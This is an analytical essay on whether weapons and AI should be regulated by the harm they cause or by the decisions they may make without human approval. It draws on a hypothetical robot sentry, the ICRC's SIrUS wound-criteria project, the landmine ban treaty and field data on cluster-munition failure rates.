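# Regulating AI by the harms it causes or by the decisions it is permitted to make

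## Two ways to draw a safety line

A safety rule for a machine needs a test for when it applies. Lawmakers can base that test on harm, so that the rule covers machines that kill or injure people or cause losses above a certain sum. They can also base it on permission, so that the rule applies whenever a machine makes a certain kind of decision without a person's approval. States have argued for decades over both kinds of test for weapons, and laws on artificial intelligence (AI) now use both, often in the same sentence. The choice matters because the two tests often cover different machines.

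An *outcome criterion* applies a rule according to the harm a system causes or is expected to cause. An *authority criterion* applies a rule according to which decisions a system may make without a human making or approving them. Lawmakers also use a *design criterion*, which depends on technical features such as a trigger mechanism or weight. These features are usually proxies. Inspectors can weigh a shell, for example, and its weight may correlate with something people object to, though hardly anyone objects to the weight itself.

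Legal theory has long had a concept similar to the authority criterion. *Rules and the Rule of Law* (Schauer, 1991) distinguishes rules that give someone the power to decide from rules that control what the decision must be. For example, a police officer with the power to ticket drivers who exceed 55 miles per hour may measure their speed but not choose the limit. An authority criterion is a rule of the first kind, about jurisdiction, applied to a machine. It determines whether the machine may make a decision, but not whether the decision is good. The distinction is not perfectly clean because, as Schauer concedes, rules about who decides often change what gets decided.

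### One sentry, three rules

Suppose an army wants an armed robot to guard an ammunition depot at night, and a manufacturer offers four models. The *self-firing gun* finds people by their body heat and shoots anyone inside the fence. The *button gun* has the same barrel and heat sensor, but a guard in a control room must press a button before each shot. The guard is tired, alarms are frequent, and the guard presses the button every time. The *net thrower* also finds people by heat and acts on its own, but it only entangles them and rarely hurts anyone. The *camera gun* also fires on its own, but it uses cameras and recognition software instead of a heat sensor. In long trials, it has shot fewer harmless people than human guards did at the same post.

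An outcome rule would forbid any sentry that the army expects to kill or seriously injure more harmless people than human guards would. An authority rule would forbid sentries from using force against a person unless a human has approved that particular use. A design rule would forbid sentries that find their targets by heat.

| Model | Outcome rule | Authority rule | Design rule |
|---|---|---|---|
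| Self-firing gun | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Button gun | Forbidden | Allowed | Forbidden |
| Net thrower | Allowed | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Camera gun | Allowed | Forbidden | Allowed |

Only the self-firing gun breaks every rule. The button gun satisfies the authority rule although it shoots the same people as the self-firing gun. The camera gun satisfies the outcome rule although no human approves anything it does, and it satisfies the design rule only because the manufacturer changed a sensor. Small changes of wording also change what the rules allow. If the authority rule covered only *lethal* force, it would allow the net thrower, but the word "lethal" would reintroduce an outcome criterion.

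The self-firing gun and the button gun could even be one product with a switch on the back. An *autonomous weapon* is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. The term describes how a weapon works at a given moment more than what it is made of. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of civil society groups that campaigns for a treaty, says in its policy brief *Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025) that any system counts if its users set it to function this way, and that these weapons are not a class like landmines or drones. An inspector who sees the sentry in its crate could therefore check the design rule quickly but could not tell whether the army will comply with the authority rule.

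### Trigger, timing and form

What triggers a rule does not determine when the rule takes effect or what it does to those it covers. People often assume otherwise, expecting outcome criteria to work after the event, through compensation, and authority criteria to work beforehand, through bans.

The economist Steven Shavell, in *Economic Analysis of the General Structure of the Law* (2003), distinguishes three times at which the law can intervene: before an act, after the act whether or not harm follows, and after harm. He also separates preventing an act from imposing a sanction such as a fine or prison. A fence around a reservoir prevents pollution before it happens. A hotel that operates without required sprinklers pays a fine even if it never has a fire. Tort law, under which victims sue for compensation, applies only after somebody has suffered a loss.

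An authority limit can work the same way as the sprinkler rule, which is a design criterion. If the depot commander bypasses the approval button, a military court can punish the commander the next morning, even if nobody came near the fence all night. The rule can also take different forms. The army might ban the self-firing mode, permit it only while a guard stays at the screen, or permit it freely and pay damages for every wrongful shooting. An outcome criterion can also apply before deployment if someone forecasts the harm. For example, a regulator could refuse to license a sentry whose trials suggest too many wrongful shootings.

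Shavell uses a small calculation to show why it matters whether the law penalises an act itself or waits for harm. Suppose an act brings a person a gain of 50 and carries a 10 per cent chance of causing harm of 1,000. The expected harm is 100, so society is better off without the act. If the law requires payment only after harm occurs, it deters only people with assets of at least 500, because a 10 per cent chance of losing 500 is an expected loss of 50, equal to the gain. If the law imposes a certain fine of 100 for the act itself, it deters anyone with assets of at least 50. The case for waiting weakens as the harm becomes less likely and as it grows relative to the responsible party's assets.

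A state's ignorance of a risk favors intervening after harm occurs. A state that does not know how dangerous an exposed live wire is will set the fine for it badly, but an injury is evidence of the danger. Early intervention looks better again when the state knows more than private parties do, as with an insecticide that only the state knows to be carcinogenic. *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984) had already listed four considerations: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer can pay, whether anyone will sue, and what administration costs. *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1984) treated the question mathematically and found that combining regulation and liability is generally better than using either alone.

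To act early, a regulator using an outcome criterion needs a reliable forecast of harm, while one using an authority criterion needs reliable knowledge of what the machine is permitted to do. These considerations do not settle which criterion should trigger regulation.

### The law of war and the bodies that make it

International humanitarian law (IHL), which limits how wars are fought, already contains an outcome criterion that applies before an attack. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes IHL and proposes new rules on weapons, describes three basic principles in its *Frequently asked questions* (2026). *Distinction* means that the parties to a conflict may direct attacks only against combatants and military objectives, never against civilians or civilian objects. Combatants are, broadly, members of the armed forces and armed groups,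 and even they are protected once they are wounded, captured or clearly surrendering. Civilians lose their protection only while they take a direct part in the fighting. *Proportionality* forbids an attack on a legitimate target if the expected incidental harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. *Precautions* require those who plan and carry out attacks to do what is feasible to verify the target, minimise civilian harm, warn civilians whom an attack may affect, and call off the attack if it turns out to be unlawful.

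In their study of customary international humanitarian law, Henckaerts and Doswald-Beck record proportionality as a rule in both civil wars and wars between states. Whether an attack breaks the rule depends on what the attacker could expect. An ICRC report on proportionality explains that incidental harm to civilians, including deaths, can be lawful only if the attacker took all feasible precautions and did not expect excessive harm. A commander who launches a grossly disproportionate attack therefore breaks the rule even if, by luck, every civilian survives.

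International humanitarian law does not explicitly prohibit AI, but the International Committee of the Red Cross interprets the existing rules as limiting what machines may decide. In its view, the legal obligations bind humans, who cannot delegate to a machine the judgement that an attack is lawful. Commanders may use software to estimate a blast radius or likely civilian damage, provided they treat the output as information and make the legal assessment themselves.

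The ICRC cannot make law, however; states do. Their main forum for particular weapons is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty under which they negotiate limits and, since 2014, have discussed autonomous weapons. Its Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) drafted a text on lethal autonomous weapons by consensus in 2026, and that November the treaty's 128 parties met to decide what to do next. According to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), opposition from the United States, Russia and others blocked a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty, although campaigners counted 98 states that supported one or were open to it. Delegates instead gave the GGE until 2028 to work out an instrument on weapons that, in the words of United Nations guidance, "identify, select and engage" targets without human intervention. They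 did not decide whether the instrument will be binding. The ICRC regretted the outcome, while the Swiss foreign ministry called it a significant step forward, in a statement reproduced in Ziegler's *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (2026).

### Lines that catch too much and too little

Any general rule will fit its purpose badly in some cases. Schauer's example is a minimum driving age of sixteen, meant to ensure that only responsible people drive. The rule is *over-inclusive* because it keeps careful fifteen-year-olds off the road, and *under-inclusive* because it lets reckless adults drive. Similarly, a restaurant's "No dogs allowed" rule excludes a well-behaved guide dog but, read literally, permits a bear. On Schauer's account, such a generalisation is a rule because officials follow it even where it fits badly. If they set it aside whenever following it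 didn't serve its purpose, it would be a rule of thumb.

Suppose the army wants to keep sentries at the depot from shooting people without good cause, and it adopts a crude outcome rule: withdraw any model that kills someone. The rule is over-inclusive because it withdraws a model that kills an armed attacker whom any guard could lawfully have shot. It is under-inclusive because it keeps a model that fires a long burst at a lost hiker and misses. A rule that counts forecast harm would handle the hiker case better, since a near miss is good evidence about what the next burst might do. The authority rule is over-inclusive because it forbids the camera gun, which wrongly shoots fewer people than guards do, and under-inclusive because it allows the button gun with its exhausted operator.

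A rule that covers too little is probably harder to fix than one that covers too much. Schauer observes that an official who lets a guide dog past a "no dogs" sign seems to claim less power than one who extends the sign to bears, but warns that this impression depends on how one weighs mistaken uses of official power against mistaken failures to use it. If the impression is right, a weapons rule that covers too little will tend to stay that way until states reopen the text, which a single state can block under the CCW's consensus practice.

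### Reasons that lapse and reasons that do not

People may want to limit a machine's authority for instrumental or intrinsic reasons. An *instrumental reason* is based on the harm the machine would otherwise do, and no longer applies if that harm disappears. An *intrinsic reason* would apply even if the machine did less harm than a human. The distinction follows an old division in moral philosophy between consequentialist ethics, which judges an act by its results, and duty-based, or deontological, ethics, which holds that some acts are required or forbidden whatever their results. *The ethical and legal case against autonomy in weapons systems* (Amoroso and Tamburrini, 2017) sorts the arguments for banning autonomous weapons in this way.

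Most organisations in the debate offer reasons of both kinds. The ICRC's position on autonomous weapons (2021) cites the difficulty of anticipating and limiting their effects, which is an instrumental reason. Three years earlier, the ICRC (2018) had given most weight to ethical considerations that apply to "dumb" and sophisticated weapons alike, and that better software would not remove. Its fuller report, *Ethics and autonomous weapon systems* (2018), calls for human control both to ensure compliance with the law and to satisfy ethical concerns. Stop Killer Robots likewise argues that machines will struggle to tell civilians from combatants, "at least in the near future", and also, without that qualification, that leaving life-or-death decisions to a machine is an affront to human dignity.

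Someone who opposed robot sentries only because they shoot the wrong people now has a reason to accept the camera gun, while someone who objects to a machine deciding to kill does not. The instrumental objection may still hold for a time, because trials at a quiet depot reveal little about how the gun would perform in an assault by soldiers who have studied the cameras. A cautious army could keep requiring human approval until it had better evidence, but it would have to keep reviewing that evidence, which a person with an intrinsic objection need not do.

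Both consequentialists and believers in duty can support outcome criteria or authority criteria. A consequentialist may support an authority limit because it is easier to check than a forecast. Schauer notes that lawmakers can also adopt a rule as a practical means to an end they hold on grounds of duty. Shavell's analysis is narrower because it measures social welfare as the benefits of acts minus the harm they do and the cost of enforcement. It leaves out intrinsic reasons, so it cannot settle whether a machine should have the authority to kill.

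The following eight cases test the criteria on four points. Four of the cases come from weapons law, and in the other four people use AI under rules of one kind or the other. The most basic point is coverage, or whether the line includes the systems that worried its drafters and excludes the others. The second is whether anyone can check compliance before a person gets hurt. The third is resistance to evasion, which matters because manufacturers and users adapt, as they did at the depot with a new sensor and a guard who always pressed the button. The last is durability, since a line based on the mistakes of current machines may cover very little once machines stop making them.

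## The Red Cross attempt to define unlawful weapons by their wounds

The law of war allows an army to kill enemy soldiers, but not with weapons that cause "superfluous injury or unnecessary suffering". This ban judges weapons by the harm they cause, and for over a century governments had no reliable way to tell which weapons violated it. In the late 1990s, experts in medicine, law and weapons worked with the ICRC to try to provide one by measuring wounds. Their work was called the SIrUS Project, after the initials of the phrase. It is probably the clearest attempt to base weapons law on measured effects, but it did not persuade the governments that would have had to apply it.

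### From one bullet to a general ban

In 1863 the Russian army introduced a bullet that exploded when it hit a hard surface. Four years later it had a version that would also explode in a human body, as Daoust, Coupland and Ishoey recount in *New wars, new weapons* (2002). The Tsar recognised the danger to troops and invited other states to discuss it. The states agreed in the St Petersburg Declaration of 1868 that the only legitimate aim of war is to weaken the enemy's forces, and that weapons which "uselessly aggravate the sufferings of disabled men, or render their death inevitable" go beyond that aim. They banned explosive projectiles weighing less than 400 grammes.

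The Declaration gave a reason based on outcomes for a rule about design. According to Greenwood's *The Law of Weaponry at the Start of the New Millennium* (1998), the reasoning rested on a comparison of weapons. An ordinary bullet could already put a soldier out of action, so an exploding one only made the wound worse or death certain. States kept artillery shells, which were just as deadly and far more destructive, because a shell could disable several soldiers at once or destroy property, which rifle ammunition could not. They also refused to count it as a military advantage that a dead soldier, unlike a wounded one, could not recover and fight again.

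States repeated the general principle in the Hague Regulations of 1899 and 1907, and again in Article 35(2) of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 supplement to the Geneva Conventions. The article bans both weapons and methods of warfare that are "of a nature to cause" unnecessary suffering. The ICRC's *Rule 70* treats the ban as customary law that also applies in civil wars. In 1996 the International Court of Justice described unnecessary suffering as harm beyond what is unavoidable in pursuing a legitimate military aim. Article 36 of the Protocol requires states to check whether using a new weapon would break this or any other rule that binds them.

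These texts gave governments little help in judging whether an actual weapon was lawful. A 1973 United Nations survey listed barbed lances, irregularly shaped bullets and projectiles filled with glass as examples of unlawful weapons. Greenwood describes these as museum pieces by the end of the century. He also found it difficult to name any weapon that entered service in the twentieth century and was generally agreed to be unlawful under the principle.

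Treaties on particular weapons were more precise, but manufacturers could design around them. In 1899 states banned dum-dum bullets, whose exposed lead tips spread open in the body, because of the large wounds they made. Robin Coupland, an ICRC surgeon, pointed out that a manufacturer could potentially produce the same wound by giving a "legal" bullet a higher velocity. In Schauer's terms, the ban on the bullet's construction was under-inclusive. Coupland's *Towards a Determination of Which Weapons Cause "Superfluous Injury or Unnecessary Suffering"* (1998), an excerpt from the project's 1997 report, proposed considering a weapon's effect on people before its technology, reversing the usual order.

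### The hospital records

The ICRC had already been collecting the necessary data so that its medical division could keep track of its own work. From January 1991, its hospitals in Afghanistan, Pakistan and Kenya, and on Thailand's border with Cambodia, filled in a form for every war-wounded patient. Staff recorded the cause of injury, the delay before admission, the size of the wounds, the number of operations, the blood transfused, and whether the patient died or lost a leg. The database eventually covered 26,636 people.

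Surgeons scored each wound from Grade 1 to Grade 3 on the Red Cross wound classification. *The Effect of Weapons* (Coupland, 1996), an earlier version of the proposal, explains the grades simply. Grade 1 is a small, low-energy wound. Grade 2 is a high-energy wound of the kind a modern assault rifle can cause. Grade 3 is anything larger.

Bullets and fragments caused severe wounds and deaths at fairly similar rates. Among 5,138 patients with bullet wounds, 9.9 per cent had a grade 3 wound, compared with 8.3 per cent of 3,157 patients hit by fragments from shells, bombs or grenades. Among patients who reached hospital within a day, 4.6 per cent of those with bullet wounds and 4.0 per cent of those with fragment wounds died. Burns were much deadlier, killing 19 of 102 patients.

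The hospitals could not count people who died before reaching them, so Coupland took field mortality from military medical publications, which put it at 18 to 22 per cent of the wounded, with little change since the Second World War. The project used the effects of conventional weapons as its baseline. As it used the term, these weapons injured people with projectiles or explosions, did not reliably hit one particular part of the body, killed a fairly constant share of their victims, and caused wounds that surgeons knew how to treat.

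The records were far from a random sample of soldiers. Coupland estimated in 1996 that fewer than 10 per cent of casualties in the conflicts concerned reached an ICRC hospital. The legal rule mainly protects combatants, but at least 35 per cent of the patients in that year's analysis were women, boys under 16 or men aged 50 and over, whom Coupland presumed to be non-combatants. Still, the data were much better than the adjectives states had previously relied on, such as "horrific" and "inhumane".

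### Four tests and two weapons

The 1996 article made nine proposals, including limits on the average hospital stay and the share of survivors who needed blood. The 1997 report reduced them to four criteria. A weapon would cause superfluous injury or unnecessary suffering if its design foreseeably produced any of these effects when someone used it against people:

- **Type of injury:** a specific disease, a specific abnormal physiological or psychological state, a specific and permanent disability, or a specific disfigurement.
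- **Mortality:** death in the field for more than 25 per cent of casualties, or death in hospital for more than 5 per cent.
- **Wound size:** grade 3 wounds on the Red Cross classification.
- **Treatment:** effects for which no well recognised and proven treatment exists.

The test of injury type covers only effects that are "specific" to a weapon. All weapons cause fear, and a bullet may blind someone, but neither effect is specific to bullets. A laser built to destroy the retina, however, blinds people by design. The criterion for wound size contains no percentage, although the 1996 version set an explicit limit of 10 per cent. Coupland explains the criterion by comparing weapons with the conventional baseline of under 10 per cent.

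An ordinary rifle bullet and a buried anti-personnel mine, which explodes under the pressure of a foot, come out differently:

| Test | Rifle bullet | Buried anti-personnel mine |
|---|---|---|
| Type of injury | Not met: the wound may be anywhere on the body | Met: the mine takes off a foot or leg |
| Mortality | Not met: 4.6 per cent die in hospital | Met: 6.2 per cent of amputation patients die in hospital |
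| Wound size | Not met: 9.9 per cent of patients have grade 3 wounds | Met: a traumatic amputation is a grade 3 wound |
| Treatment | Not met: surgeons have established methods | Not met: surgeons can treat the wound, though with more operations |

Mines are also much harder on survivors than bullets are. In the 1996 data, people who survived mine amputations spent an average of 32 days in hospital and had four operations, compared with 18 days and about two operations for people with bullet wounds. Three-quarters of the mine survivors needed a blood transfusion, compared with about one in six of those with bullet wounds.

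The difference in hospital deaths is less certain than it looks in the table. With samples of this size, the 95 per cent confidence interval is about 3.8 to 5.4 per cent for bullets and about 4.6 to 7.8 per cent for mine amputations, so both include the 5 per cent limit. Coupland had proposed a limit of 7 per cent in 1996, when the figure for mine amputations was 6.4 per cent, so the mine would have passed the mortality test. It would have failed on other grounds under either version, but for a weapon judged on mortality alone, a small change in the limit or the sample could have changed whether it was lawful.

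Coupland also tested other weapons against the criteria. Chemical and biological weapons, exploding bullets, dum-dum bullets and blinding lasers each met at least one criterion, and states had already banned them all. This match between the criteria and existing bans is weaker evidence than it looks, because the group wrote the criteria to separate conventional weapons from the rest and left buried mines out of the conventional baseline. Coupland's list also omits weapons whose fragments X-rays cannot detect, which states had banned in 1980.

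The criteria did not rank weapons by how much harm they do. A rifle passes, although Coupland estimated that rifles kill about a quarter of their casualties. A weapon designed to confuse or calm people would fail the test of injury type even if everyone survived. The criteria make sense if the purpose is to exclude abhorrent kinds of injury, and Coupland wrote that people seem to abhor weapons whose designers use medical knowledge to attack particular functions of the body. They are harder to defend as a measure of unnecessary suffering.

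### Half of an equation

Military lawyers objected most strongly that the criteria left out military necessity. In *The review of weapons in accordance with Article 36* (2003), Justin McClelland, a British Army lawyer who reviewed new land equipment, wrote that the project provided "only half the equation", because nobody can call an injury superfluous without first deciding what is militarily necessary. Greenwood thought the medical study had considerable value but made the same point. People may find a weapon more abhorrent if soldiers cannot take cover from it, but that also helps it disable more of the enemy. Experts at a conference in Lucerne in the 1970s had already described the legal test as a kind of equation between suffering and military need.

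Coupland's treatment of anti-tank weapons supports the critics. A weapon powerful enough to destroy a tank may kill a large share of the crew and so exceed the mortality limits. Coupland accepted that the limits could not settle whether such a weapon was lawful, because armies need to destroy tanks. Once the project allowed military need to override the limits for weapons used against tanks and ships, it could not easily reject the same argument for other weapons.

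Coupland answered that doctors were describing effects, and that legal and moral judgement could follow. This did not fully fit the original proposal, which offered the criteria as a way to determine which weapons broke the rule. By late 1999 the ICRC had resolved the inconsistency by revising the proposal. A state would now establish whether a weapon's design caused any of the listed effects. If it did, the state would weigh those effects against the weapon's military usefulness and ask whether it could reasonably achieve the same purpose by other lawful means.

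The revision met the legal objection but lost most of the precision that had made the project attractive. Two governments could now agree about the wounds a weapon causes and still disagree about whether it is lawful. There is no equivalent of a hospital database for a weapon's military usefulness. Greenwood's list of relevant factors includes cost, supply and the safety of the troops who use the weapon, and reviewers have no common unit for comparing these with a lost leg.

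The critics offered no more precise test. W. Hays Parks, for decades a leading Pentagon lawyer on weapons, proposed asking whether suffering was "clearly disproportionate to the intended objective", and the US Defense Department's manual adopted this approach. Adams, in *W. Hays Parks and the Law of War*, calls this test workable but writes that the meaning of unnecessary suffering remains contentious.

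In this form the objection is specific to the law of war, where weapons are meant to injure people and the treaty forbids only injury that serves no sufficient purpose. A legislature regulating a civilian machine can set a maximum number of deaths. Critics may still raise a milder version of the objection, since most dangerous products are also useful, but the legislature can apply a limit on deaths without weighing those benefits.

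### Design, use and medical care

The effects of a weapon also depend on the person who uses it. A sniper who aims at heads will kill a larger share of victims than a soldier who fires the same rifle at a distant trench. Coupland therefore tried to separate the effects of design from the effects of use. A rifle's design allows its bullet to deposit up to 2,500 joules of energy in the body. How many people the weapon hits and who they are depend on its use, while the part of the body hit may depend on either. The project counted only the foreseeable effects of design.

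The distinction works well for a mine that removes feet, but less well for death rates, which always depend on aim, range and the victim's luck as well as on the weapon. As the ICRC argued, pooling thousands of cases evens out much of this variation, but the pooled rate applies only to the conditions in which armies happened to use the weapon. At Lucerne, a British military lawyer had suggested that a weapon should be unlawful only if it "inevitably" caused disproportionate suffering, while other experts thought its effects in "normal" use were enough. McClelland later took normal intended use as the standard, so a reviewer must know how a weapon is meant to be used as well as how it is built.

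Any rule that relies on measured harm has this difficulty. If one owner uses a machine carefully and another uses an identical machine recklessly, their injury figures will differ. A regulator must then decide how much of the difference to attribute to the machine.

A narrower problem is that death rates partly reflect the quality of medical care, since the same wound may kill a patient in a remote clinic and heal in a well-equipped hospital. Coupland replied in 1996 that ICRC hospitals, with their basic technology and general surgeons, often gave better care than the countries at war could normally provide. The figures should therefore not be discounted, he argued, because of advanced treatment that hardly anyone could reach. That is a fair answer for the wars in the database, but an army with fast evacuation and specialist surgeons would have different death rates. A weapon could also stop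 meeting the treatment test once doctors find a cure. Critics at the project's 2001 meeting questioned the wound classification too, but that dispute has little bearing on laws outside medicine and war.

### Before the first casualty

Article 36 requires states to review new weapons while they are still developing or buying them, when there are no hospital records of the wounds these weapons cause. McClelland, who had to carry out such reviews, described the lack of medical evidence as the main difficulty in assessing a new method of injury.

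According to McClelland, reviewers can fill some of the gap with computer models, test firings, scientific reports and evidence from countries that already have the technology. An army that develops a new way to injure people has probably also studied how to protect its own troops from it, and that research may include medical findings. The Swiss government had proposed a laboratory method for checking whether bullets were likely to cause large wounds, and Coupland thought the test of wound size could work in the same way.

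The other criteria differ in how easily a reviewer can apply them before a weapon is used. If engineers build a device to set off seizures, a reviewer can identify the type of injury from the intended mechanism, but cannot tell from the design whether hospital mortality will be 4 or 6 per cent. The criteria closest to a design rule can therefore be applied earliest, while the numerical limits on deaths, which look most objective, require the most evidence of actual harm.

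The problem was especially hard for the weapons that most worried Coupland, the "non-lethal" devices that manufacturers were then promoting, which used chemicals, sound or other forms of energy. Coupland warned that a developer who discovers which dose disables someone temporarily also learns which dose disables permanently or kills, and that nobody can control the dose on a battlefield. But Coupland conceded that it was debatable whether the criteria covered an agent that briefly made people unconscious and left no lasting effects. The book chapter *The Deaths of Combatants* similarly notes that the medical guidelines are hard to apply to electromagnetic, pharmacological and neurological weapons, which may cause no obvious injury and could even reduce casualties.

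Every outcome criterion that takes effect before deployment depends on a forecast, so the lack of early evidence is a problem for all of them. The people who know most about a new product usually want to sell or use it. McClelland warned that manufacturers' documents emphasize a weapon's strengths, and Greenwood observed that outsiders can rarely make an informed assessment of a new weapon's medical effects or military value.

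### The 2001 meeting and its aftermath

From 29 to 31 January 2001, the ICRC brought government experts to Jongny-sur-Vevey in Switzerland to discuss the SIrUS Project. Daoust's *ICRC Expert Meeting on Legal Reviews of Weapons and the SIrUS Project* (2001) lists twenty participating states, including the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France. Daoust and colleagues report that the experts did not broadly accept the project's specific proposals, although all acknowledged the importance of legal reviews under Article 36. According to McClelland, participants were most uneasy that the balance with military necessity was missing, but they generally welcomed the attention to scientific evidence.

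The attempt survived as a review procedure. The experts called for rigorous, multidisciplinary reviews, especially of weapons that injure by unfamiliar means. In December 2001, according to the ICRC's *Second Review Conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons*, the treaty's members also encouraged further efforts to limit the wounding potential of small-calibre weapons, a much smaller task than judging all weapons by their effects. In 2006, the ICRC published *A Guide to the Legal Review of New Weapons* to help states set up or improve their procedures.

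Sweden already had the kind of body the experts recommended. Since 1974, a committee of legal, military, medical and technical specialists had reviewed weapons for the country's armed forces. The committee could notify the government of problems but could not halt production. Few other states had any formal review procedure in 2002. Almost two decades later, Adams found that very few of the 174 states bound by Article 36 were conducting reviews.

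Outsiders can seldom check the reviews that do take place. McClelland argued that governments would never give an international agency the necessary performance data, because the data would expose the limits of their forces. Redacted data would be useless for an audit. A state can therefore collect excellent medical evidence about a weapon and decide that military need outweighs it, while other states have no way to examine either the evidence or the military need.

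## Treaties on landmines, cluster munitions and blinding lasers

Around the time the ICRC's experts were looking for a general measure of unnecessary suffering, governments were banning weapons one class at a time. A 1995 protocol to the CCW banned blinding lasers. The 1997 Mine Ban Treaty, also called the Ottawa Convention, banned anti-personnel mines, and a 2008 treaty banned cluster munitions, which scatter small bombs over a wide area. Governments adopted all three because of the harm these weapons do, but the tests they wrote mostly concern how a weapon works, so an inspector can apply them without hospital records. The inspector also doesn't have to weigh harm against military need, the problem that had stalled the SIrUS Project, because the negotiators already did so for each class of weapon.

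### The trigger of a mine

Each party to the Mine Ban Treaty undertakes "never under any circumstances" to use, develop, produce, stockpile or transfer anti-personnel mines, according to the text published by the United Nations Mine Action Service (UNMAS). Article 2 limits the ban to mines that are "designed to be exploded by the presence, proximity or contact of a person" and "will incapacitate, injure or kill one or more persons".

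- "Mine" means a munition for placing under, on or near the ground or another surface, where a person or vehicle will set it off, according to Mine Action Review's *Anti-Personnel Mine*. An artillery shell is not a mine, however many people it kills.
- "Presence, proximity or contact" covers pressure plates, tripwires and sensors that detect someone nearby. A manufacturer cannot escape the ban by fitting a different sensor, as the maker of the camera gun did at the depot.
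- "Of a person" includes soldiers, so nobody has to show that a mine is likely to hurt civilians.
- "Will incapacitate, injure or kill" is the only part about harm, and it sets a low bar. It excludes a flare that lights up when someone walks into a wire, but includes a mine that only breaks a toe. Unlike the SIrUS criteria, it does not compare a mine's wounds with those of other weapons.

The trigger matters because it removes the decision about whom to harm. The ICRC points out in a guide to the treaty that soldiers have to aim and fire most weapons, but the victim sets off an anti-personnel mine. The soldier who buries the mine chooses a place and may have an enemy patrol in mind, but nobody chooses who steps on it, perhaps years later, or checks whether that person is a soldier, a wounded soldier trying to surrender, or a child.

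A claymore is a mine that stands above ground and sprays steel balls in one direction. The treaty allows a soldier to watch the path and fire the claymore by wire, but forbids the soldier to attach a tripwire and leave, though the steel balls and the wounds are the same. The definition is therefore a design criterion with much the same effect as an authority criterion. It keeps a human in charge of the decision to strike a person by banning the mechanism that makes that decision unnecessary. Campaigners against autonomous weapons have since borrowed the wording.

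### The dispute over "designed to"

The definition in the 1996 version of the CCW's protocol on mines, reproduced by the National Security Archive, covered only mines "primarily designed" to explode because of a person. A manufacturer could therefore argue that a mine fell outside the definition because it had another primary purpose. The 1997 negotiators dropped "primarily", but many governments wanted to keep their anti-vehicle mines, so the treaty needed another way to distinguish them from anti-personnel mines.

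Landmine Monitor's *Antivehicle Mines with Antihandling Devices* describes the treaty's rule on anti-vehicle mines with anti-handling devices and the dispute it started. Under the treaty, a mine for use against vehicles does not count as an anti-personnel mine just because it has such a device. The device protects the mine from removal by going off when someone tries to tamper with the mine or "otherwise intentionally disturb" it.

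A soldier who lifts a mine out of the ground disturbs it "intentionally", but a farmer who accidentally hits it with a hoe does not. The International Campaign to Ban Landmines, the coalition that pressed for the treaty, has argued since 1997 that the ban covers any anti-vehicle mine that an innocent act like the farmer's can set off. Several governments have argued that the treaty does not cover anti-vehicle mines at all, however sensitive their fuzes.

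On the campaign's reading, an inspector can tell whether the treaty covers a mine by nudging it at a test range and seeing whether it explodes, while the governments' reading requires finding out what the designers meant it to do. The campaign's reading fits the purpose of the treaty better, because the farmer is in the same position as someone who steps on an anti-personnel mine. But the phrase "designed to" refers to a purpose, which gives the governments' reading some support.

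Canada dealt with a related gap when it wrote the treaty into national law. Its *Anti-Personnel Mines Convention Implementation Act* covers mines "designed, altered or intended" to be set off by a person and "capable of" injuring people. A soldier who adjusts the fuze of a lawful mine so that a footstep sets it off would break this law, whatever the manufacturer intended.

These disputes concern a small share of mines. Most anti-personnel mines are easy to recognise, and governments can count and destroy them. According to Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026), 94 countries had finished destroying their stockpiles by 2026, a total of more than 55 million mines. The number of states with mined land fell from 99 in 1999 to 57 in 2024.

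Casualties are a poorer guide to whether the definition works, because they depend heavily on where wars are fought and on states that never joined, including Russia. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) reports at least 6,929 people killed or injured in 2025, the highest number since 2020. That figure includes casualties from other explosives left over from war, and at least 84 per cent of the victims were civilians.

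### One per cent of the bomblets

Cluster munitions were harder to define. A legal note in the United Nations' *Convention on Cluster Munitions* explains that their opponents could not say much about unnecessary suffering, because the fragments wound soldiers in much the same way as those of ordinary shells. Opponents argued instead that the weapons' effects were indiscriminate. A cluster munition hits everyone in a wide area, and some of its bomblets fail to explode and can kill people long afterwards.

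When negotiations began in Oslo in 2007, some governments thought better engineering could solve the problem of unexploded bomblets. They proposed exempting bomblets with a self-destruct mechanism, or cluster munitions whose failure rate stayed below a limit such as 1 per cent. A limit on failures would have been close to an outcome criterion, because unexploded bomblets go on to injure people.

The M85, an Israeli bomblet, was the best argument for this approach. An artillery shell carries 49 of them, each with a slow-burning charge that is supposed to destroy it if it doesn't explode on impact. Governments widely regarded it as the most reliable bomblet available, and many that stocked it said fewer than 1 per cent failed. King, Dullum and Østern (2007), in *M85*, compared these claims with what clearance teams found after two wars.

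British commanders in Iraq in 2003 assumed a failure rate of 0.74 per cent. A bomb disposal expert who worked there remembered finding two to four duds from each shell, or roughly 4 to 8 per cent, though nobody kept systematic records. The evidence from southern Lebanon, where Israel used the M85 in 2006, is much better. King and colleagues studied six strike sites in detail and reached firm figures for three: at least 9.6 per cent, 11.5 per cent and 12.2 per cent.

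Israel had not released data on how many shells it fired, so the researchers worked out the strikes from traces on the ground. They left out shells that had opened too low or not at all, even though those shells leave many duds, so these figures understate the danger to residents.

One bias, however, raised the measured failure rate. Clearance teams had reported the sites because they contained duds, so a strike that left none would never have entered the study. This bias is too small to explain the gap. If each bomblet independently had a 1 per cent chance of failing, about 39 per cent of shells would leave at least one dud, and the average failure rate among those shells would be about 2.6 per cent. Three sites cannot establish an average for the whole war, as King and colleagues acknowledge, but they are enough to discredit the claim of under 1 per cent.

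### Why a test range could not settle it

Norway's 2006 tests of the M85 may have been among the most careful anywhere. Of 9,408 bomblets, 104 failed, or 1.11 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 0.9 to 1.3 per cent. Even this unusually large trial could not show whether the M85 met a 1 per cent limit under test conditions.

The test conditions were also favourable, because the bomblets landed on flat, hard gravel, where the impact fuze nearly always worked. The self-destruct mechanism was therefore needed only 35 times, and it failed in 9 of them. Without it, the failure rate would have been only slightly higher, at 1.38 per cent. On mud, snow or thick vegetation, many more bomblets would have depended on this mechanism, which the trial had barely tested.

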